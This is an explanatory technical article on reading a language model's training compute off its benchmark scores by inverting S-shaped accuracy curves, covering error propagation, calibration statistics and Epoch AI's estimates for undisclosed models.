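# Reading a model's training compute off its benchmark scores

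## Effective compute and S-shaped benchmark curves

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, and accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. When researchers plot accuracy against the logarithm of training compute for a series of similar models, the points tend to follow an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat where the models do little better than guess, steep in the middle, and flat again where they answer nearly all the questions correctly.

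Someone who knows only a model's score can also use such a curve in reverse, to find the compute that corresponds to that score. This is the model's implied compute. Researchers use it to estimate the size of a training run when a company has not disclosed it, and to express progress from one model to the next as a multiple of compute.

### Raw and effective compute

Raw training compute is the number of FLOP that a developer actually spent. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters (its adjustable numbers) on every piece of text, the standard approximation is

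C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and word fragments of the training text. Of the six operations per parameter and token, about two go into computing the model's prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also the budget that Meta states in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

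Hardware records sometimes provide a check on the formula. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training runs, multiplied the 1,720,320 GPU-hours used to train Llama 2-70B by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 40%. The result was 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 8.4 × 10²³ from the formula. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N counts only the active parameters. Databricks' DBRX has 36 billion active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

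Effective compute adjusts raw compute for how well the developer used it. It is the compute that a fixed reference recipe would need to produce an equally good model. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that training an image classifier to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They multiplied a model's parameter count and its number of training tokens by factors that grow exponentially with the years since a reference date, and defined effective compute from the two products. Using data from about 230 models, they estimated that the effective compute from a given amount of raw compute doubled every 8.4 months. At that rate, a run two years after the reference date would count for about seven times its raw FLOP.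 The 95% interval on the doubling time is roughly 5 to 14 months, which gives a multiple between 3 and 28.

Two choices sit inside the definition, and each can change the answer a good deal.

A model's effective compute depends partly on the reference recipe. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared two ways of training to the same quality: a smaller model trained almost until it stops improving, or a model 2.7 times larger that stops much earlier. The larger model needed 65% less compute. Its effective compute is almost three times its raw compute if the reference is the old habit of training nearly to the end, but equal to its raw compute if the reference already stops early. The gap is larger in a current case. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Measured against DeepSeek's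 recipe, the two models have the same effective compute.

A better recipe also doesn't multiply compute by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size against data reduces the compute needed by a factor of two to four, depending on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this as a limitation of effective compute, which reduces all such advances to one dimension, but keeps the concept as a useful abstraction. That seems right for comparisons across a factor of ten or so in compute, but a single multiplier means much less across a factor of 100,000.

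The other choice is how to define "equally good". Ho and colleagues used prediction loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token in unseen text. Lower is better. Loss is smooth and tracks pretraining closely, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, so o3 has more effective compute than GPT-4o when the two are compared by capability, and perhaps much more, but no more when they are compared by loss.

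Rates of progress differ in the same way. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, from May 2025, put overall algorithmic progress at about 4.5 times a year in effective compute, with a guess of somewhat under 3 times for progress in loss alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by estimated capability, without using loss, and measures how the compute needed to enter each group has fallen over time. None of these rates is firm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

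Outsiders mostly work with benchmark accuracy because it is public for nearly every notable model. Companies rarely publish losses, and the losses they do publish are hard to compare. When OpenAI released loss figures for 13 of its base models in November 2026, it had measured them on text from its own codebase, as *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can make a loss figure harder to interpret.

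### Why accuracy follows an S-curve

Loss can fall along a simple power law for a long time, but accuracy cannot rise along one because it has limits at both ends. Random guessing scores 25% on average on four-option questions, and no model can score above 100%. For this reason, *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) fits a sigmoid, a function that is nearly flat at both extremes. The upper limit is often below 100%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, on which correct answers can be marked wrong.

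The rise between the limits is gradual because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose each question becomes solvable at a particular amount of compute. Accuracy at a given compute is then the share of questions whose thresholds lie below it. If the thresholds cluster around a middle value on the log scale, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, so the shape depends partly on the question set. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, shows the lower half of this curve. In Epoch AI's data, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored near chance, and above that level accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

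Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted sigmoids to the scores of 36 models on two broad benchmark collections, BIG-Bench and MMLU. The models covered 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. When Epoch held out the largest models and predicted their scores by extrapolating one order of magnitude in compute, the mean error was 6 percentage points. Scores on individual tasks were more erratic, and some did not follow a sigmoid at all.

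The logistic function is the usual sigmoid, but it is a convenient choice rather than an established law. Krajewski and colleagues rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores zero, call the result Q, and fit −log Q = A/C^α. This curve is also S-shaped against log compute, but it is asymmetric, steepest at 37% of its height rather than the logistic curve's 50%. The two curves can pass through the same mid-range points and still differ near the ends.

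### One-step and two-step fits

A reference curve needs calibration models, whose scores and compute are both known. The direct way to fit the curve is to relate accuracy to compute in one step. In the common version, which *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024) credits to Lukas Finnveden and David Owen, the inverse sigmoid of a model's score is a linear function of log compute.

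The slope and the constant can differ from one model family to another. A separate curve for each family fits better, but a family may have only three to five models. A pooled curve uses more data but ignores real differences in training recipes. *Sloth* (2024) describes Owen's pooled approach as less accurate but more general. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) avoids the problem by comparing families through their measured capabilities instead of their compute, so its approach does not help estimate compute.

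The two-step method predicts loss from compute, then accuracy from loss. For Llama 3, Meta trained small models on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers of ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy, including the older and larger Llama 2 models to add points at higher accuracy. Together, the two fits only slightly underestimated the score of the 405-billion-parameter model, whose training compute was more than three and a half orders of magnitude above that of the largest small run.

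Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did the same at the research institute AI2 with a "ladder" of 16 small models, and wrote out both steps:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the loss on the correct answer, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each task. The ladder used less than 1% of the compute of its two target models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were within 2 points of the actual scores on four of the eight tasks, and the average error across all eight was about 4 points.

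The first of these equations takes N and D separately because equal compute does not guarantee equal loss. AI2's 7-billion-parameter target trained on about 4 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends for its size, and used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. With the published coefficients for MMLU, the equations predict an accuracy of about 51.5% for this model, and about 53% for one that uses the same FLOP on 37 billion parameters and 0.74 trillion tokens, close to the recommended balance. A given loss or score therefore corresponds to a range of (N, D) pairs with different amounts of compute, and running the two steps backwards yields a single compute estimate only if the balance between N and D is fixed first. Epoch AI's 2023 study fixed it at the optimum by converting each model's loss into "scaled compute", which is effective compute measured by loss: the compute that would reach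 that loss with N and D in the best proportion.

The two groups disagree about which method predicts better. Bhagia and colleagues merged their two steps into one formula and found it less robust; on one task, its predictions did not vary with model size at all. Krajewski and colleagues found the reverse. Their direct law had a mean relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% for a two-step logistic fit, which they attribute to errors in the first step growing in the second. The experiments differ enough to explain much of this disagreement. Bhagia and colleagues, at AI2, fitted seven free constants to the final results of 16 models, while Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, fitted two constants to a much larger set of runs, all with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. For inversion, the one-step curve has a clearer advantage because it needs no loss figure.

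### The curve and its inverse

Write x = log₁₀ C, so that one unit of x is one decade of compute. The logistic reference curve is

A(x) = g + (u − g) / (1 + exp(−k(x − x₀)))

It has four parameters:

- g, the floor, is the score at the bottom of the curve, usually what guessing would earn.
- u, the ceiling, is the score at which the curve levels off.
- x₀, the midpoint, is the log compute at which accuracy is halfway between floor and ceiling.
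- k sets the steepness. At the midpoint the curve rises by k(u − g)/4 per decade.

The floor and ceiling are often assumptions more than measurements. Krajewski and colleagues estimated their floors by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. Bhagia and colleagues had no ladder models near the top of the curve, so they added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to constrain the fit. With that point included, their fitted ceilings were 99% or 100%.

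To invert the curve, subtract the floor from both sides and turn the fractions over:

1 + exp(−k(x − x₀)) = (u − g) / (A − g)

Subtract 1. On the right, (u − g) − (A − g) leaves u − A on top:

exp(−k(x − x₀)) = (u − A) / (A − g)

Take the natural logarithm of both sides, and divide by −k, which turns the fraction inside the logarithm upside down:

x = x₀ + (1/k) ln[(A − g) / (u − A)]

The implied compute is 10 to the power x. The fraction is the score's distance above the floor divided by its distance below the ceiling. Its logarithm is the logit, or log-odds, of the score after rescaling so that the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1.

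An invented benchmark has four-option questions, some of them mislabelled, with g = 0.25, u = 0.95, k = 1.5 and x₀ = 24. At the midpoint, 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy is 60% and rises at about 26 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A model that scores 70% is 0.45 above the floor and 0.25 below the ceiling, a ratio of 1.8. The natural logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588, and dividing by k gives 0.392. Adding this to x₀ gives x = 24.392, so the implied compute is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting 24.392 back into the curve returns 70%.

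The formula has no finite answer at or beyond either limit. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as A falls towards g, and to plus infinity as A rises towards u. Outside the limits the fraction is negative and has no real logarithm. Some real scores fall at or below the lower limit. In Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond results, Llama 2-70B scored 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, and DeepSeek LLM 67B scored 21%. Each model was trained with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, but with a floor of 25% the formula gives no finite estimate for either. Epoch AI attributes below-chance results to models failing to understand the question format.

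### Three questions for one number

People invert the curve for three different purposes. The resulting compute estimate is like a school's "reading age". A child with a reading age of eleven reads as well as a typical eleven-year-old, but reading age is a poor guide to the child's actual age.

Implied compute estimates the compute a developer actually used only if the model's training recipe was about as efficient as the one used for the calibration models, with a similar balance of parameters and data and similar post-training. A company that keeps its compute secret usually keeps its recipe secret too.

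Others want to know how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to earn the same score. This is effective compute measured by task accuracy, and this kind of quantity matters when a company's safety policy sets thresholds in effective compute. Estimating it requires no assumptions about the actual training run, but it does assume that the score reflects the same ability in the new model as in the calibration models, and that the reference recipe behaves as expected at scales where perhaps nobody has tried it.

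Some people only want to know how capable the model is. For them, compute is just a unit of measurement, and another unit would work as well. They need the benchmark to be a good proxy for the wider ability they care about.

In the GPQA data, Llama 3-70B scored 38% with an estimated 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with an estimated 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A reference curve through the Llama model would give DeepSeek-V2 an implied compute of at least 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is too high by a factor of about eight as an estimate of the compute DeepSeek used, though it may be about right for what Meta's recipe would have needed to reach the same score. The two models' capabilities are hard to tell apart on this test, because their scores differ by only four points and the standard deviation of that difference is about 4.2 points, based on the 3.7 points Epoch AI lists for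 Llama 3-70B's score and the 2.0 points it lists for DeepSeek-V2's.

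## How errors in a score become errors in compute

A benchmark score is an estimate of how often a model answers questions of a given kind correctly. A model that gets 119 of 198 questions right could easily have got 112 or 126 right on another 198 similar questions. Each of these scores corresponds to a different amount of compute on the reference curve. Seven extra correct answers roughly double a model's implied compute in the steep middle of a typical curve, but can raise it seventyfold near the top.

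### The error formula

This example uses a test of 198 four-option questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and an illustrative reference curve that is not fitted to data. The curve has a floor g of 0.25, an assumed ceiling u of 0.95 and a steepness k of 0.686 per decade of compute. At its midpoint it rises by 12 percentage points per decade, the trend Epoch AI reported for GPQA Diamond. The midpoint x₀ is left unspecified because changing it multiplies every compute estimate by the same factor.

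The inverse of the curve is

x = x₀ + (1/k) [ln(A − g) − ln(u − A)]

Differentiating with respect to the score A gives

dx/dA = (1/k) [1/(A − g) + 1/(u − A)] = (u − g) / [k(A − g)(u − A)]

A small error in the score, multiplied by this derivative, gives the error in log compute:

SE(x) ≈ SE(A) × (u − g) / [k(A − g)(u − A)]

SE is the standard error, the typical size of a random error. The multiplier is the reciprocal of the curve's slope, so it grows without limit as the score approaches the floor or ceiling. On the worked curve, an error of one percentage point in the score changes implied compute by about 21% at a score of 60%, and by a factor of about two at 30% or 90%.

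If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of a score is √(A(1 − A)/n), where n is the number of questions. At 60% on 198 questions this is 3.5 points, which the formula converts to 0.29 decades of compute. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, or 0.57 decades. The implied compute is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 3.7 in either direction, and the uncertainty is not noticeably smaller at any other score on this test.

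The formula treats the curve as a straight line near the score, which works in the middle but not near the ends. A more reliable method is to put both ends of the score's interval through the inverse curve:

| Score | 95% interval for the score | Lower end of implied compute | Upper end of implied compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.6% to 36.4% | no lower bound | 1.3 decades above the estimate |
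| 40% | 33.2% to 46.8% | 1.1 decades below | 0.7 decades above |
| 60% | 53.2% to 66.8% | 0.6 decades below | 0.6 decades above |
| 80% | 74.4% to 85.6% | 0.6 decades below | 0.8 decades above |
| 90% | 85.8% to 94.2% | 1.0 decades below | 2.7 decades above |

At 90%, the interval runs from about a tenth of the estimate to about 500 times it. The straight-line formula would give 1.3 decades (a factor of 20) on each side, which badly understates the upper end. The Wilson interval, which many statisticians prefer for proportions, ends at 93.4% instead of 94.2%, and this lowers the upper limit on compute by a factor of nine. Mathematicians call a calculation ill-conditioned when, as here, a small error in the input produces a large error in the output.

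When the score is 30%, the lower end of its interval falls below the guessing floor, where the inverse curve has no value. The score therefore sets no lower limit on compute, only an upper limit of about 22 times the estimate.

A longer test narrows these intervals, but the number of questions needed depends on the score. By the straight-line formula, estimating compute to within a factor of two takes about 700 questions at a score of 60% and about 3,800 at 90%.

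A curve can predict scores accurately from compute and still give poor estimates of compute from scores. Where the curve is flat, even a large error in compute barely changes the predicted score. The mean error in Epoch AI's 2023 study was 6 points, which corresponds to a factor of about three in compute at scores around 60% on the worked curve. At 90%, a score 6 points higher would be above the curve's ceiling, so it would not correspond to any amount of compute.

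### A wrong ceiling or floor

Every interval in the table is based on a ceiling of exactly 95%. A model that scores 90% is 5 points below that ceiling, but it would be 10 points below a ceiling of 100% and only 2 points below a ceiling of 92%. With the rest of the curve unchanged, moving the ceiling to 100% cuts the model's estimated compute about tenfold, and moving the ceiling to 92% raises the estimate more than twentyfold. For a model that scores 60%, the same two changes move the estimate by factors of only 1.6 and 1.4.

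Adding questions doesn't reduce this error. Checking the answer key helps, but few benchmarks have been checked thoroughly, and the error rate can vary within a single benchmark. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a re-examination of MMLU that found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 of its subjects.

The other way to find the ceiling is to estimate it from the calibration models, but this fails if they all score far below it. Suppose they all score between 30% and 50%. With slight changes to the steepness and midpoint, curves with ceilings of 92% and 100% can pass through the same points as the worked curve at 30% and 50%, and stay within 0.1 percentage points of it in between. But at a score of 90%, the curve with the 100% ceiling gives about a sixth of the worked curve's implied compute, and the curve with the 92% ceiling gives about 15 times the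 worked curve's figure. A test would need about 240,000 questions to bring the standard error of even one calibration score down to 0.1 points.

This follows from the derivatives of the curve, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) write out in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* for a sigmoid whose floor and height are both free. The derivative with respect to the height is the logistic term, which is close to 0 at the bottom of the curve and close to 1 at the top. It is 0.07 for a model that scores 30% on the worked curve. Raising the ceiling by one point therefore raises this model's expected score by only 0.07 points, and a small shift in the midpoint cancels the change.

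Bhagia and colleagues faced this problem with their ladder of small models. They added an artificial data point at perfect accuracy to keep the fit from breaking down on noisy tasks and on tasks that were too hard for the small models. This settled the problem by assuming that a perfect model would agree with every entry in the answer key. The assumption is fairly harmless when predicting a score of around 50%, but it largely determines the result when estimating compute from a score of 90%.

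A two-step curve's highest reachable score may also be far below its nominal ceiling. In Bhagia and colleagues' fit for MMLU, the loss on the correct answer never falls below 0.45, or about 77% accuracy, however large the model and its training set. No finite amount of compute therefore corresponds to a score of 80% on this curve, even though the fitted ceiling is 100%.

Their fit for ARC Challenge levels off even lower, at about 68%. Their 13-billion-parameter model scored about 63%, 11 points more than they had predicted. Under the published equations, reaching 63% would take on the order of 100 times the 5 trillion tokens that the model trained on. The exact multiple is unreliable because the coefficients are rounded, but an 11-point error in predicting the score has become a roughly hundredfold error in estimating the training data.

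A wrong floor also distorts compute estimates, mainly for models with low scores. On the worked curve, lowering the floor from 25% to 20% raises the implied compute of a model scoring 30% about tenfold. The chance rate is the natural choice for the floor, but models sometimes score well below it. In Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond data, Mistral 7B scored 14%, with a listed standard deviation of 2.1 points, so bad luck is unlikely to explain why it fell so far below 25%. A model that mishandles the question format has a lower floor than one that guesses in the correct format.

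### Noise in the score

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of random error. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. Data noise comes from the test containing only a finite sample of the possible questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

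The standard error √(A(1 − A)/n) covers both the choice of questions and chance in the model's answers for a single run. It is probably somewhat too large for estimating compute from the score if the calibration models answered the same 198 questions, because an unusually easy set raises their scores along with the new model's, and the reference curve moves up to match. The remaining error comes from chance in the model's answers and from questions that happen to suit one model more than another. In this respect the intervals in the table are too wide, although they leave out several other errors.

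One source of error in a score is noise from training. A developer who stopped a run slightly earlier, or shuffled the training data differently, would get a slightly different score. Bhagia and colleagues measured this noise by testing the last ten checkpoints (saved versions) of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on MMLU, 0.4 on ARC Challenge, about 1 on OpenBookQA and 1.9 on BoolQ.

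Heineman and colleagues studied the same effect in larger models. They also trained 20 models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their random starting values, and the other ten only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more from checkpoint to checkpoint also varied more between these runs. Checkpoint noise is therefore a guide to how much a score would change if the developer trained the model again, and measuring it takes little compute.

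Across the last 30 checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the score, as a percentage of the score itself, was 1.2% on MMLU, 1.4% on ARC Challenge, 2.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 8.9% on a 500-problem version of the harder MATH benchmark. For a model that scores 60%, noise of 1.4% is 0.8 points, which adds almost nothing to the 3.5 points of sampling error on a 198-question test. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the sampling error at 60% is only 0.4 points, so noise from training can be larger.

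Adding questions to a benchmark eventually stops reducing the noise in its scores. Heineman and colleagues tested a benchmark of about 30,000 machine-written questions and found more checkpoint noise in it than in any of their other benchmarks. A sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy was less noisy than all 30,000. Averaging scores over the small models' final checkpoints worked better, and reduced the error of scaling predictions on 20 of 30 tasks. Analysts can do the same for calibration models whose developers publish checkpoints, but a company that hides its compute rarely publishes any.

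The way a tester runs a benchmark adds further error. Epoch AI gave every model the same instructions on GPQA Diamond but used different sampling settings. The temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, was 1.0 for the Claude and GPT models and 0.7 for the Llama models. The listed standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 4 points. At a score of 60% on the worked curve, a difference of 4 points corresponds to a factor of about two in compute.

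Changing the question format can produce an entirely different curve of score against compute. Bhagia and colleagues fitted their main curves to a format that takes the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. They also tried the more familiar format, in which the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In that format, their 7-billion-parameter model stayed at chance until about 70,000 training steps, then improved abruptly and afterwards slowly. The 13-billion-parameter model made the same jump at about 20,000 steps. Its batches were twice as large, and by the 6ND formula both jumps came at roughly 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. No sigmoid fitted the resulting points. A score from one format is therefore of little use for estimating compute from a curve fitted to the other, even when the questions are identical.

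### Errors in the calibration models

The reference curve depends on the accuracy of the compute figures behind it, and for some well-known models these are rough. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Its figure for GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rests on a speculative parameter count and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Estimates based on disclosed figures can also disagree. For Llama 3-70B, the parameter and token counts give 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation give 9.8 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI uses the geometric mean of the two.

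An error shared by all the calibration models' compute figures shifts the whole curve sideways. If every figure is double the true value, every compute estimate read off the curve is doubled too. Errors that vary from model to model spread the points out horizontally and flatten the fitted curve. For example, if the calibration models' true compute has a standard deviation of 0.7 decades and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 decades, the slope of a straight-line fit comes out about 15% too shallow. Inverting that fit to estimate compute from scores then exaggerates every model's distance from the average, in decades, by about 18%.

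Models trained with the same compute would get different scores even if the compute figures were exact. Heineman and colleagues compared open models whose training compute was within 10% of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gap between the best and worst was 6% of the average score on MMLU, 16% on GSM8K and 41% on a MATH benchmark. They count this spread as signal, because a developer choosing between recipes wants a benchmark that separates them. For someone estimating compute, it is another source of error and can be the largest. If the average score were 60%, a gap of 41% would be about 25 points, which corresponds to a factor of about 100 in compute at the worked curve's steepest slope.

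Because of this spread, Zhang and colleagues fit an upper boundary instead of an average. About 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute score at or below their curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 42% on GPQA. Reading it in reverse, from score to compute, gives a rough minimum for the compute behind a score, but no maximum. In tests on later open models, the boundary held up well on four of six benchmarks, but the one for mathematics kept rising, so a minimum read off an old mathematics curve would soon be too high.

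Discarding scores that have no inverse biases the compute estimate. For example, a model whose true accuracy on the worked test is 26%, just above the 25% floor, will score 25% or less in about 37% of runs. If an analyst drops those runs, the estimates from the remaining ones, averaged on a log scale, will be roughly ten times too high. Dropping scores above the ceiling makes the estimate too low. To correct this, the analyst can keep scores at or below the floor as upper limits on the model's compute, and scores above the ceiling as lower limits.

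### Inverting a fit or regressing compute on score

Laboratory scientists face the same problem. A chemist, for example, tests samples with known concentrations, fits a curve to the readings and uses the curve to find the concentration of a new sample. Statisticians call this calibration, and *Topics in Statistical Calibration* (Greenwell, 2014) describes two main approaches to it.

The classical estimator, which dates back to Churchill Eisenhart in 1939, fits the reading as a function of the concentration and inverts the result. Inverting a benchmark curve is the same procedure, with scores as readings and log compute as the concentration. The alternative is to regress the concentration directly on the reading, so that no inversion is necessary. Confusingly, statisticians call this the inverse estimator. For a straight line and a single reading, the two have a simple relationship:

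inverse estimate = (1 − R²) × calibration average + R² × classical estimate

When the line explains almost all the variation in the readings (an R² close to 1), the choice of method makes little difference. Greenwell's example uses 32 water samples with known arsenic content and has an R² of 0.994. For a new sample that reads 3 micrograms per millilitre, the two methods give estimates of 2.941 and 2.945. But with an R² of 0.7, direct regression would move a model's estimated compute from two orders of magnitude above the calibration average to 1.4, a fourfold reduction.

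Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether this pull towards the average is desirable. In 1967, Krutchkoff used simulations to argue that direct regression gave smaller squared errors than the classical method. Williams replied that squared error was the wrong criterion, since no unbiased estimator of the unknown value has finite variance. In 1969, Krutchkoff concluded that the classical method was better for large samples when the unknown value lay outside the range of the calibration data. Greenwell finds neither method clearly better overall, but prefers the classical method when the experimenter chose the calibration values and direct regression when they are a random sample from the same population as the unknown.

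The public models used for calibration are not a designed experiment, and an undisclosed flagship model is hardly a random draw from them. Developers usually build flagships to be larger than earlier models, so direct regression, which pulls the estimate towards the average of those earlier models, will tend to make it too low. The curve relating scores to compute is also S-shaped, and Greenwell notes that direct regression works poorly on curves with flat ends. Inversion therefore seems the better default for benchmark scores, as long as its intervals reflect the real uncertainty.

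One can also justify the pull as prior knowledge. Hoadley showed in 1970 that direct regression is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis that starts from the belief that the unknown resembles the calibration samples. For training compute, an analyst often has better prior information, such as the number of chips a company owns. If the hardware rules out more than ten times the estimated compute, the upper limit for a model scoring 90% comes from the hardware, and the score sets only the lower limit.

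### Intervals without an end

A full interval has to include the uncertainty of the fitted curve as well as that of the new score:

SE(x)² ≈ [variance of the new score + variance of the fitted curve at x] / slope²

The worked example leaves out the second variance, so its intervals would be wider for a real benchmark. Leaving out the first variance is at least as serious. Greenwell re-examines a published analysis of how acidity changes after death, in which researchers estimated the time corresponding to a pH of 6.0. They treated the reading as exact and obtained an interval from 3.3 to 4.3. Including the variation of a single reading makes the interval more than twice as wide, from 2.6 to 5.0.

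Another weakness of the formula is that it always produces a finite, symmetric interval, even when the data don't justify one. A sounder method is to draw a band around the fitted curve that should contain 95% of new readings, then draw a horizontal line at the observed reading. The interval is all the x values where the line lies inside the band. For a straight-line fit, this is closely related to Fieller's method for ratios. If the fitted slope is clearly different from zero, the result is an ordinary interval. Otherwise it can be the entire number line, or two separate pieces that extend to infinity in opposite directions.

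An infinite interval is often the correct answer, even though it may look like a failure of the method. At a score of 30%, for example, the interval has no lower bound. The straight-line formula would give a symmetric interval with a lower limit at one hundredth of the estimate, but the data don't support that limit.

When the interval is hard to derive mathematically, the analyst can use a bootstrap. Each run resamples the calibration errors, refits the curve, adds a random error to the new score and uses the refitted curve to convert that score to compute. After thousands of runs, the middle 95% of the compute estimates form the interval. Some simulated scores will fall outside the curve's limits; at 30% on the worked test, about 6% do so from sampling error alone. These must be counted as infinitely low or infinitely high compute values. Software that silently drops them repeats the selection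 bias described above and can make an unbounded interval look finite.

### The working range

Laboratories routinely use the same S-shaped curve as benchmark studies. They call it the four-parameter logistic, after its floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness. It is commonly used in ELISA, a test that measures the concentration of a substance such as a protein through a colour change. At very low concentrations the colour barely differs from the background, and at very high ones it stops getting stronger.

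Laboratory staff therefore define a working range, the span over which the curve is steep enough for a reliable result. They don't convert a reading outside it into a precise concentration. If the reading is too high, they dilute the sample and measure it again.

A benchmark can have a working range too, once the analyst decides how much error is acceptable. Suppose the 95% interval must stay within a factor of ten of the estimate. On the worked test, scores from about 41% to 83% meet this condition, and they span about four orders of magnitude of compute. A stricter limit would shrink the range, and no score would meet a limit of a factor of three. Uncertainty about the ceiling adds to the error and so lowers the upper end of the range.

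Switching to a harder or easier benchmark is the closest equivalent to diluting a sample. The new benchmark needs its own reference curve, with calibration models that score in the middle of it. GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond shows why the lower limit matters. On the worked curve, the compute interval for that score extends 2.6 orders of magnitude below the estimate, so a model trained with 1/400 of the estimated compute could plausibly have gotten the same score.

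## Epoch AI's compute estimates for undisclosed models

The EU AI Act sets requirements for providers of general-purpose AI with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Many leading developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate which models exceed that threshold. Epoch AI's list of models above it had 33 entries by mid-2025. For several of the best-known models on the list, the main evidence was their benchmark scores.

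### From scores to an estimate

Benchmark scores are a last resort in Epoch's database. According to the documentation page Epoch AI's *Estimation*, Epoch first looks for a compute figure from the developer. Failing that, it counts operations or works from hardware records. When the details for both methods are too scarce, it inverts benchmark curves:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, such as MMLU and GPQA, for models with known compute and for the undisclosed model.
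2. Fit a sigmoid of score against training compute for each benchmark separately.
3. Find the compute at which each curve reaches the undisclosed model's score, and take the median across benchmarks.
4. Repeat the exercise on models with known compute, leaving them out of the fit, to see how large the errors are.
5. Combine the result with any evidence about the developer's computing resources.

The median limits the effect of a saturated benchmark. If five benchmarks implied 1, 2, 3, 8 and 500 times 10²⁵ FLOP, the median would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would stay there even if the highest value were infinite. But the median doesn't correct an error that all the benchmarks share. A better training recipe raises scores on most benchmarks without more compute, so the resulting compute estimates are too high.

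Epoch tried to reduce this problem through its choice of calibration models. For models from 2024, it fitted a curve to the Llama 3 family alone, then used only models that were at least as efficient, meaning they scored at least as high for their compute as the curve predicted. Including less efficient models would have lowered the reference curve and raised the compute estimate for a given score. The restriction is sensible because Epoch expected models such as GPT-4o to be more efficient than Llama 3. However, a model that scored high by luck is more likely to pass the filter than an equally efficient model that scored low by luck, which raises the curve a little and lowers the compute estimates.

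### The estimates and the 10²⁵ line

According to its notes, Epoch imputed (filled in) the compute of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o from benchmark scores. GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5 have no notes of their own, but they appear in the same block as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, so the same explanation apparently applies to them.

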